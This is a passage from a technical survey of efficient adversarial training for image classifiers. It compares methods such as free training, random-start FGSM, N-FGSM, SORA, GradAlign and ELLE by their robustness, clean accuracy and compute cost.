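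Under a ten-step attack aimed at a random wrong class, the ResNet-101 scored 49.7% and the ResNet-152 scored 52.5%. These results showed that PGD training could work on ImageNet, but the amount of computation doesn't explain the whole improvement over 3.9%. The networks, batch sizes and use of clean images also differed, and Kannan and colleagues counted the worst of several attacks. Both sets of figures come from targeted attacks, which are easier to resist than attacks that may cause any error, so neither is comparable with the usual CIFAR-10 results.

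## Cheaper attacks during training: reused gradients, random starts and varied steps

Seven-step PGD training uses seven of its eight gradient passes per batch for the attack. Researchers have reduced this computation in two ways. Some methods take the attack's gradients from passes that training already makes. Others return to a single step and try to prevent it from failing by varying its starting point, its size or the pixels it changes.

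### Reusing gradients

Continuing the backward run of a weight update down to the pixels adds little work and gives the gradient that an attack needs. Shafahi and colleagues built free adversarial training on this idea. It handles each batch as follows:

1. Add the current perturbation $\delta$ to the images.
2. Make one gradient pass, which gives the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
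3. Update the weights.
4. Move every value of $\delta$ by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient, then clip $\delta$ to the budget.
5. Repeat these steps until the batch has had $m$ rounds, then take the next batch but keep $\delta$.

Each batch takes $m$ passes, and every pass updates the weights as well as the attack. Shafahi and colleagues divided the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training.

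The drawback is that the perturbations are out of date, because each one is computed with the weights from before the latest update. In the first round on a new batch, the perturbations were also computed for the previous batch's images. That first round makes up half of all weight updates when $m = 2$ and an eighth when $m = 8$. Repeating a batch could also make the network forget the others. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by repeating batches in ordinary training. Even with 16 rounds, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above the 87.25% of a PGD-trained network.

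Their main CIFAR-10 results, at a budget of 8/255, were:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, $m = 2$ | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, $m = 4$ | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, $m = 10$ | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With $m = 8$, free training matched PGD training in about a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100, free training reached 25.88% robust accuracy, compared with 22.76% for PGD training, and its clean accuracy was also higher.

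Free training saved less time on ImageNet. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, free training of a ResNet-50 took 3,016 minutes and reached 31.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Two-step PGD training took 10,435 minutes and reached 36.4%, with clean accuracy about 4 points higher. Free training came within half a point of that robust accuracy with a ResNet-152, which took about 2.4 times as long to train as the ResNet-50, or roughly 7,200 minutes. At nearly equal robustness, free training therefore saved about 30% of the training time, compared with about 70% for the less robust ResNet-50.

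*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) criticises free training for repeating batches, since a network could overfit to whichever classes a batch contains. Free training is still in use, however, and produced the robust models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, saved passes in another way. A perturbation enters the network only through the first layer, $f_0$, so the chain rule splits the attack's gradient into two factors:

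$$\nabla_\delta L = p \cdot \frac{\partial f_0(x + \delta)}{\partial \delta}.$$

Here $p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing $p$ takes a full pass, while the other factor needs only the first layer. Their method, YOPO-$m$-$n$, runs $m$ rounds, each of which computes $p$ once and holds it fixed for $n$ attack steps. It adds up the weight gradients at the $m$ resulting perturbations and updates the weights once. The paper counts $m$ full passes per batch, though the weight gradient at the last perturbation needs one more.

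With a wide network on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step PGD | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| Ten-step PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as ten-step PGD training and slightly more robust. But Zhang and colleagues note that YOPO-5-3 takes about as much computation per epoch as five-step PGD training, which took more than three times as long overall. Much of the speed-up must therefore come from running fewer epochs.

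If the first layer is a plain convolution, it is linear, so the second factor never changes and all $n$ steps go in the same direction. Three steps of 2/255 are then equivalent to one step of 6/255, and YOPO is close to free training with a different step size. Zhang and colleagues describe free training as essentially YOPO with $n = 1$, except that it updates the weights in every round. When Shafahi and colleagues used the same network and batch size as YOPO, free training reached 48.03%, practically the same as YOPO-5-3. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) analyzes YOPO's convergence by treating the frozen gradient as an inexact version of the true one.

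### Random starts

Free training takes full-size single steps, as FGSM training does, yet it produced robust networks. Wong and colleagues suspected that the starting point made the difference. Free training starts from an old perturbation, and there is little reason why one made for other images should be a good start. They guessed that any start other than zero would do. Their random-start FGSM training draws a starting perturbation $\delta_0$ uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ for every pixel value, and then computes

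$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}\left(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta_0, y)\right),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\right).$$

One pass finds the perturbation and a second updates the weights. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Start | Step size $\alpha$ | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
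| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| Zero, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.21 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| Random, stopped early | 16/255 | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.81 |

The early-stopped runs ended when accuracy under five-step PGD, measured on a single training batch, dropped suddenly. This preserved some robustness but lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points, because training ended long before its planned finish.

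The step size affects how many pixel values end at the edge of the budget. A value reaches the edge if it starts within $\alpha$ of that edge, which happens with probability $\alpha / 2\epsilon$. That is 50% for a step of $\epsilon$, 62.5% for $1.25\epsilon$ (10/255 here) and 100% for $2\epsilon$. With a step of $2\epsilon$, every example ends at a corner of the permitted region, as in plain FGSM training. Robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255, but steps only slightly larger, above 11/255, led to catastrophic overfitting.

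Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random start in 2017, using half the budget for the start and half for the step. Wong and colleagues compared that version with their own on MNIST over ten runs each. The older version averaged 34.58% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed. The newer one averaged 86.21% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. Most of the improvement came from drawing the start uniformly, and using the full step with the old start did not help.

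Because FGSM training had often produced misleading gradients, Wong and colleagues also checked the result without using an attack. They trained MNIST networks small enough for exact verification at a budget of 0.1. After random-start FGSM training, 96.8% of digits were proven safe from every permitted change, compared with 96.7% after PGD training. This is strong evidence that the robustness is real, at least for small networks on an easy dataset.

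The reason the random start helps is less clear. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), it mainly helps training recover from catastrophic overfitting, rather than preventing it, by sometimes leading the attack back to a harmful direction. As evidence, the paper reports that plain FGSM training also worked when it switched to PGD for a few batches after each collapse. Recovery becomes less likely late in training, when the learning rate is small, which would explain why long runs still fail.

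Random starts also fail at larger budgets, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) found that robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 46.08% to zero when the training budget rose from 8/255 to 12/255. The paper's text also lists 8/255 among the budgets where random-start training fails on CIFAR-10, but its table gives 46.08% for that budget. Free training also failed at larger budgets. In the same test, it averaged 32.4% when trained at 12/255, with a standard deviation of 23 points, and zero when trained at 16/255.

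### Where the speed-up comes from

Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about 6 minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original PGD code on the same kind of GPU. Most of this speed-up has nothing to do with the single step. They gave PGD and free training the same improvements, namely a cyclic learning rate and lower-precision arithmetic, and looked for the fewest epochs that each method needed to reach 45%. Multiplying the epochs by the passes per batch gives the number of passes for each training image:

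| Training | Epochs | Passes per batch | Passes per image | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PGD code | 205 | 8 | 1,640 | 4,965.71 |
| Original free code | 205 | 1 | 205 | 674.39 |
| Faster PGD | 10 | 8 | 80 | 17.49 |
| Faster free | 80 | 1 | 80 | 17.44 |
| Faster random-start FGSM | 15 | 2 | 30 | 6.34 |

(For free training, each round on a batch counts towards an epoch, so 80 epochs with $m = 8$ go through the images ten times.)

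Overall, training became about 783 times as fast. The shorter schedule, lower precision and smaller network made PGD training 284 times as fast, and replacing PGD with a single-step attack made training only another 2.8 times as fast. Each single-step epoch took about a quarter as long, but training needed 15 epochs instead of 10. Free training lost its advantage over PGD because it benefited less from the cyclic learning rate.

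The 45% target also favors single-step training. The longer PGD run with the same improvements reached 50.69% robust accuracy, 4.6 points more than the 46.06% from random-start FGSM training, but took 5.7 times as long to train. Wong and colleagues claim that their method is as effective as PGD training, but they base this on the older PGD result of 45.80%, which also came from a weaker test.

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues compared random-start FGSM training with free training on a ResNet-50:

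| Training | Budget | Clean | Robust | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| Free, $m = 4$ | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
| Random-start FGSM | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| Free, $m = 4$ | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

Robust accuracy was about the same, but random-start FGSM training lost 3.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy. Lower-precision arithmetic explains part of the difference in time, since it alone would have cut free training to 38.76 hours. Most of the rest comes from the number of passes over each image, which was 92 for free training and 30 for random-start FGSM training. The latter also used small images at first and larger ones later. When Wong and colleagues gave free training the same schedule and 30 passes, its robust accuracy at 4/255 was at most 27.81%. They had not tuned the schedule for free training, so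 it might do better with one that was.

### More noise and other starting points

De Jorge and colleagues wanted a single-step method that would also work at large budgets, and they suspected that clipping cancelled part of the step. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and the random start raises a pixel by 14. An upward FGSM step of 8 brings the total change to 22, and clipping cuts it back to 8. Clipping the noise alone would also have given 8, so the step has no effect. Earlier methods avoided this by keeping the noise within the budget.

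Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the training image rather than as part of the attack. It draws noise $\eta$ from a range twice as wide, between $-2\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$, takes a full step from the noisy image, and does not clip the result to the budget:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \eta + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\right).$$

At a budget of 8/255, a training pixel can therefore move by up to 24 levels, although the attacker at test time is still limited to 8. The method takes two passes per batch, as in plain FGSM training, and stores nothing extra.

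The result counts against Andriushchenko and Flammarion's earlier suggestion that random starts help mainly by making the perturbation smaller, which keeps the loss closer to linear. With a step of $\epsilon$, the average squared change to a pixel is $\epsilon^2$ for FGSM and about $0.67\epsilon^2$ for random-start FGSM. For N-FGSM it is about $2.3\epsilon^2$, if the direction of the step is independent of the noise, yet training remains stable. Without noise, every larger step that de Jorge and colleagues tried led to collapse. With noise of up to $\epsilon$, a step of $1.25\epsilon$ gave 49.68% robust accuracy but a step of $1.5\epsilon$ gave zero, so larger steps seem to need more noise.

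On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM reached 44.36% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 19.0% at 16/255, while plain FGSM training scored zero at both. These results are about equal to those of GradAlign, the local-linearity penalty, which takes three times as much computation. On ImageNet, the gain over a random start was smaller, with 17.12% against 16.49% at 6/255. At 2/255, plain FGSM training did as well as N-FGSM.

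Ten-step PGD training remained more robust than N-FGSM, and its lead grew with the perturbation budget. De Jorge and colleagues say it takes ten times as much computation, but counting the weight update, it takes 11 passes and N-FGSM takes two, a ratio of 5.5. N-FGSM needed some tuning. With a wide network, they doubled the noise for CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and on SVHN they had to shorten the step at the largest budgets.

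Other methods choose the starting point more deliberately. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) explains that when the loss is too curved for one large step from the clean image, a step from a better starting point may still reach the harmful region. According to Teymourian and colleagues, FGSM-PGI (prior-guided initialisation) aims to produce stronger examples by starting from perturbations made earlier in training. This adds no attack steps but can take a lot of memory. Storing one perturbation per training image takes about 154 million numbers for CIFAR-10 and about 190 billion for ImageNet at 224×224 pixels, which is 190 gigabytes at one byte per number.

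A starting point shared across images avoids this storage. A single perturbation for all of CIFAR-10 would have only 3,072 values, and one carried over from the previous batch needs no more space than the batch. The batch momentum initialisation in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) is meant to make the training examples more varied. But in the ablation by Wong and colleagues, starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.37% robust accuracy, slightly less than the 44.01% from random noise. A shared start therefore has to improve on noise, which takes almost no computation to generate. The ablation did not test reusing each image's own saved perturbation, which could be more useful.

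LIET, another single-step method, tries to remove information about the correct label from the perturbation. The idea builds on earlier work such as *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023), which describes an experiment that made perturbations with different labels for the same images. The paper concludes that, after a collapse, the label information in the perturbation dominates the network's predictions. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) lists LIET at 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with 1.31 times the training compute of FGSM.

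### Which pixels move, and how far

Mehouachi and Jabari argue that moving every pixel by the full budget becomes dangerous when a few pixels hold most of the gradient. They measure the concentration of a gradient $g$ with the participation ratio, a quantity borrowed from quantum mechanics:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2.$$

The ratio $\mathrm{PR}_1$ measures roughly how many pixel values contribute to the gradient. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have gradients of equal size, the ratio is 3,072. If only 30 have nonzero gradients, again of equal size, it is 30. The cosine between the gradient and the FGSM direction is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1 / 3072}$, which is 1 in the first case and about 0.1 in the second. In the paper's training runs, the ratio dropped sharply as catastrophic overfitting began. This fits the paper's explanation but does not show which change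 caused the other.

Their method limits the perturbation with a different norm, so that pixels with small gradients move less:

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i) \left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad 1 \le q \le 2.$$

At $q = 1$ this is FGSM, and at $q = 2$ the perturbation points along the gradient itself. The limit applies to the perturbation's $p$-norm, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. No fixed choice worked well everywhere. On CIFAR-10, training collapsed at high values of $p$, while values of 2 or 4 gave only 20% to 40% robust accuracy. The method therefore chooses $q$ separately for each image to reduce the angle between the perturbation and the gradient by a set fraction, $\beta$, which was 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for CIFAR-100. This adds a few sums over a gradient that FGSM already computes, and training took 1.02 times as long as FGSM training.

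They presented the method at NeurIPS 2025 as *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. The following results are for a wide network on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second:

| Budget | Random-start FGSM | N-FGSM | Adaptive norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 80.14% / 35.77% | 74.73% / 41.65% | 79.81% / 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 61.65% / 0.00% | 62.56% / 30.17% | 71.12% / 32.13% |
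| 16/255 | 69.20% / 0.00% | 52.89% / 22.50% | 58.43% / 25.89% |

At 8/255, the adaptive method's gain in robust accuracy over N-FGSM is not much larger than the variation between runs, but its clean accuracy is 5 points higher. The adaptive method scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD at 8/255, almost 9 points more than under AutoAttack. De Jorge and colleagues found a gap of under 4 points for N-FGSM on a smaller network. PGD results alone would therefore overstate the adaptive method's robustness.

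Lowering $p$ also weakens the attack, which may explain part of the effect. If every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image had a gradient of the same size, each would move by 78% of the budget at $p = 32$ and 60% at $p = 16$. The clean accuracies are consistent with weaker training examples, but such examples usually lower robust accuracy, which rose slightly here.

On ImageNet at 6/255, the adaptive norm scored 19.79% under PGD, while N-FGSM scored 17.12%. Mehouachi and Jabari took the N-FGSM result from de Jorge and colleagues rather than rerunning the method. Their network had also been pretrained on clean images, so this result is weak evidence about training from scratch.

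Another remedy is to vary the step length. De Jorge and colleagues multiplied the finished random-start perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1. This avoided collapse at every budget they tested and produced more robust models than Kim and colleagues' method, which uses extra computation to test several step lengths for each image.

SORA, by Teymourian and colleagues, combines random lengths with an estimate of how far the step should go. Let $s$ be the sign of the gradient $g$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Along the FGSM direction, the loss is approximately

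$$L(\theta, x + \alpha s, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha \|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, s^\top H s.$$

If the loss curves downwards in this direction, it is highest at $\alpha^* = -\|g\|_1 / (s^\top H s)$. Computing $H$ directly would be far too slow, but the weight update already needs a pass on the altered image. Continuing that pass to the pixels gives a second gradient, $g' \approx g + \alpha H s$. Substituting it into the formula gives

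$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - v}, \qquad v = \frac{s^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

For a linear loss the two gradients are equal, so $v$ is 1 and the step can be as long as allowed. SORA replaces the $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the step at $2\epsilon$. At a budget of 8/255, it reaches the cap when $v$ is above about 0.68. When $v$ is zero, the step is only about 5 levels. Training on a batch then goes as follows:

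1. Move every image to a random point within the budget and compute $g$.
2. Give every pixel value its own step length, drawn uniformly between zero and the current $\alpha^*$.
3. Take the step without clipping to the budget, keeping only the limits of a valid image.
4. Make one more pass, update the weights, and use $g'$ to update a running average of $v$ for the next batch.

This takes two passes per batch, and the running average requires storing only one extra number. The method assumes that the loss curves in much the same way for the next batch as for the current one. Teymourian and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that the weights change little between batches and that catastrophic overfitting affects nearly all images at once.

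The cosine between the same two gradients also gives an early warning. In one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, it began to fall around batch 3,775, before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. Any single-step method could include this measurement with almost no extra computation.

SORA's clearest advantage was on PathMNIST, a collection of medical tissue images. It scored 35.54% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM scored 1.90% and plain FGSM training 0.42%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its lead over N-FGSM was smaller (18.56% against 15.52%), but its clean accuracy was almost 8 points higher. SORA used the same settings throughout, while the other methods used the best published ones. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for those methods, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

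The SORA paper attributes the failures of single-step training to a lack of variety in step length, but its ablation on PathMNIST gives this little support. Removing the random lengths barely changed accuracy under ten-step PGD, from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the curvature-based step size reduced it to 17.23%. Most of the robustness therefore came from adapting the step to curvature. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, SORA chose the largest allowed step in nearly every batch after the first few, so the curvature estimate had almost no effect. There, SORA differed from N-FGSM mainly in using less noise at the start and more in the step.

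## Regularised training: penalties that replace or support the attack

Random starts, extra noise and varied step lengths all change the attack. Another approach keeps the attack short and adds a penalty to the training loss. Some penalties keep the loss close to linear within the perturbation budget, so that one or two attack steps produce a nearly worst-case perturbation. Others keep the network's output on an altered image close to its output on the clean one.

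### Steepness and curvature

If the loss is linear within the perturbation budget, the FGSM loss equals the worst-case loss, so training on it reduces the worst-case loss. Making the loss more linear doesn't conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. A linear loss can be steep or shallow, and the network is still fragile if the slope is steep.

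Curvature also does harm of its own. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximated the loss by a quadratic and derived bounds on the smallest change that causes an error. In one dimension, suppose the loss must rise by $c$ before the prediction changes, and let $g$ be its slope and $\nu$ its curvature. The smallest harmful change $r$ then satisfies

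$$g r + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu r^2 = c.$$

With $g = c = 1$, the attacker needs $r = 1$ if the loss is linear, but only $r = 0.5$ if $\nu = 4$.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then measured the curvature of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 before and after 20 epochs of extra training on adversarial examples. The extra training greatly reduced the curvature and made FGSM nearly as effective an attack as 20-step PGD. At a budget of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD, while the retrained network's was 61.0% and 56.9%. Lower curvature might have been only a by-product of robustness, so they tested whether reducing it directly would make a network robust.

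### CURE: curvature regularisation

Their method, CURE, uses no adversarial examples. It minimises the loss on clean images plus a penalty on how much the gradient changes over a short distance $h$:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_x L(\theta, x + hz, y) - \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \right\|_2^2.$$

The direction $z$ is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1. Penalising the curvature in every direction would require computing far too many gradients, and the gradient direction is a good single choice because the loss tends to curve most there. The cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 in the adversarially trained one, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

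The penalty needs two backward passes to the pixels, compared with about ten for a strong attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it for 20 epochs to networks already trained on clean images, so their results do not show what CURE achieves from scratch. Reducing curvature gave most of the robustness of PGD training, but not all of it. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a ResNet-18 scored 36.3%, compared with the 43.7% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training. A wide network scored 41.4%, compared with their 45.8%.

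### LLR: local linearity regularisation

CURE compares gradients at two nearby points, so it can miss curvature elsewhere in the budget. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, searched the whole budget for the point where the straight-line approximation is worst:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| L(\theta, x + \delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \right|.$$

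While wide networks were being trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, $\gamma$ was around 10 with one or two PGD steps per batch, and the finished networks had no robustness. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. The test was a multi-targeted attack, which aims at every wrong class in turn and succeeds if any attempt works.

A small $\gamma$ limits what an attacker can do. The triangle inequality gives, for every permitted $\delta$,

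$$\left| L(\theta, x + \delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y) \right| \le \left| \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \right| + \gamma(\epsilon, x).$$

LLR penalises both terms on the right. If $\delta^*$ is the point that the search for $\gamma$ finds, the training loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon, x) + \mu \left| \delta^* \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \right|.$$

The second penalty keeps the slope shallow. Removing it lowered robust accuracy from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. The bound is exact, but training only approximates $\gamma$ with a short gradient search, so training does not guarantee that the network is robust.

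LLR saved the most time on ImageNet. At a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained using LLR with a two-step search reached 47.0% robust accuracy on 1,000 images, while one trained with 30-step PGD reached 39.7%. The LLR model's clean accuracy was also higher, at 72.7% against 69.2%. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processor cores. Training with 30-step PGD needs 31 gradient passes per batch, so LLR took about as long as six passes per batch, while two-step PGD training needs three. At 16/255, LLR needed ten steps. Both methods reached about 6% robust accuracy, but LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

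On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues reported 52.81% accuracy for LLR under the multi-targeted attack, compared with 49.79% for PGD training on the same network. They used 15 search steps, so LLR improved robustness here but did not save computation. A two-step version reached 44.50%.

### GradAlign and the role of random starts

GradAlign came out of an attempt by Andriushchenko and Flammarion to explain why random starts help FGSM training. A random start with step size $\alpha$ usually leaves a smaller total perturbation than plain FGSM, because some pixels first move one way and then the other. The average squared change per pixel is

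$$-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}.$$

For the recommended step of $1.25\epsilon$, this is $0.79\epsilon^2$, which matches a plain FGSM step of about 7/255 when the budget is 8/255. So they trained with a 7/255 step and without random starts. The network scored 45.35% under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 45.60% with random starts and 36.35% with a full 8/255 step. All three runs used early stopping. For a step of $2\epsilon$, the formula gives $\epsilon^2$, the same as plain FGSM, and Wong and colleagues had found that random-start training collapses at that step size.

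This is good evidence that random starts help mainly by shrinking the perturbation, at least at this budget. Stability doesn't always require smaller perturbations, since N-FGSM uses larger ones and stays stable. Shrinking the step also has a limit, because the network then trains only on perturbations smaller than those an attacker may use.

The edge-detecting filter in the four-filter network shows how a loss can become so curved that FGSM fails. The filter's output passes through a rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero and blocks the gradient there. On a clean image, most of the outputs were slightly negative, so few patches contributed to the gradient. Faint noise pushed nearly half of the outputs above zero, so the gradient came from a different set of patches.

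With a single filter and equal outgoing weights, the cosine between the two gradients is

$$\frac{n_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{clean}}\, n_{\text{noisy}}}},$$

where the counts are the numbers of patches with a positive output in both images, in the clean image and in the noisy image. If 4 patches are active in the clean image, 50 in the noisy one and 2 in both, the cosine is 0.14. The filter and its outgoing weights also grew much larger than the others, so it dominated the whole network's gradient. Networks do not start out this way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a randomly initialised network of this type, with many patches and filters, has a cosine of at least 0.5, and close to 1 for small budgets.

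GradAlign trains on FGSM examples and penalises this disagreement directly, using a random point $x + \eta$ within the budget:

$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) + \lambda \left( 1 - \cos\left( \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y) \right) \right).$$

It needs no search, unlike LLR, and it ignores the length of the gradients, unlike CURE.

The penalty's drawback is that it requires double backpropagation. It depends on input gradients, which come from a backward pass, so computing its gradient with respect to the weights requires storing that pass and differentiating through it. Training took about three times as long as FGSM training, or roughly the time of six gradient passes per batch.

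The following results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The gradient-length penalty is $\lambda\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$.

| Training | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Random-start FGSM | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with gradient-length penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM with CURE penalty | 47.25% | 25.38% |
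| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse, but two-step PGD training was slightly more robust than any of them and takes only three passes. GradAlign is much more useful at 16/255, where two-step PGD training collapsed in some runs and adding GradAlign raised its average to 29.80%. FGSM with GradAlign had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255. The drop at 8/255 was about as large as the usual difference between PGD and AutoAttack, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no sign of gradient masking.

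The penalty weight was fairly easy to set in these experiments. At 16/255, any $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% accuracy under PGD, while some runs collapsed at smaller values. Training did not collapse at 8/255 when run for up to 200 epochs, or at 32/255, though clean accuracy there was only 23%. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training stayed stable even at 6/255, and GradAlign did not help.

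### ELLE: linearity without second derivatives

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, removed the gradients from the penalty. Their method, ELLE, picks two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ within the budget and a third point between them, $x_c = (1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b$, with $\alpha$ drawn between 0 and 1. If the loss is linear, its value at $x_c$ is the matching weighted average of its values at the other two points. ELLE adds the squared difference to the FGSM loss:

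$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) + \lambda \left( L(x_c) - (1-\alpha) L(x_a) - \alpha L(x_b) \right)^2.$$

For a smooth loss, the difference in brackets is approximately $-\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times the second derivative along the line from $x_a$ to $x_b$. The penalty therefore measures curvature using three loss values, and a normal backward pass gives its gradient with respect to the weights.

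On a ResNet-18, ELLE took 6.29 minutes, compared with 5.06 for FGSM training and 15.89 for GradAlign. ELLE took surprisingly little longer than FGSM training, since its three additional points should raise the number of passes from two to five. This is probably because a GPU with spare capacity can process the additional points alongside the others. A larger network leaves less spare capacity. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports training times on a wide network of 8.49 hours for ELLE, 5.02 for random-start FGSM training and 3.44 for N-FGSM.

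Abad Rocamora and colleagues noticed that FGSM training does not need the penalty until shortly before a collapse. In their adaptive version, ELLE-A, $\lambda$ starts at zero. It jumps to its maximum whenever the linearity error is more than two standard deviations above its average so far, and then decays. They compared the penalties on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
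|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified LLR | 75.02% | 42.18% | 42.81% | 16.92% |
| CURE penalty | 77.74% | 43.60% | 52.49% | 18.25% |
| GradAlign | 80.50% | 44.66% | 44.35% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 80.13% | 42.78% | 59.73% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 79.81% | 44.32% | 59.21% | 18.03% |
| Ten-step PGD | 79.11% | 46.95% | 59.64% | 24.77% |

The penalties differ little in robustness, and ELLE is the fastest of them. At $\epsilon = 16/255$, ELLE also has much higher clean accuracy than GradAlign, whose clean accuracy varied by 15 points between runs. The LLR results come from a simplified version that replaces the search for $\delta^*$ with one random point, so they are weak evidence about the original method.

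ELLE is less impressive when compared with N-FGSM, which adds only noise. With a wide network and a 200-epoch schedule, N-FGSM scored 41.86% under 20-step PGD at 8/255 and ELLE scored 39.41%. At 26/255, N-FGSM collapsed to zero while ELLE kept 14.25%. On ImageNet at 2/255, ELLE-A was slightly less robust than plain FGSM training. The penalty is therefore mainly useful as protection against collapse at large budgets or in long runs, and that protection is imperfect. Abad Rocamora and colleagues saw no collapse with ELLE in any setting, but one of the three runs in Pan and Yao's benchmark probably collapsed.

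### TRADES: a penalty on changes in the output

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from a different split of the problem. A network fails under attack either because it already misclassifies the clean image, or because it classifies the clean image correctly but a permitted change alters the prediction. TRADES has one term for each kind of failure:

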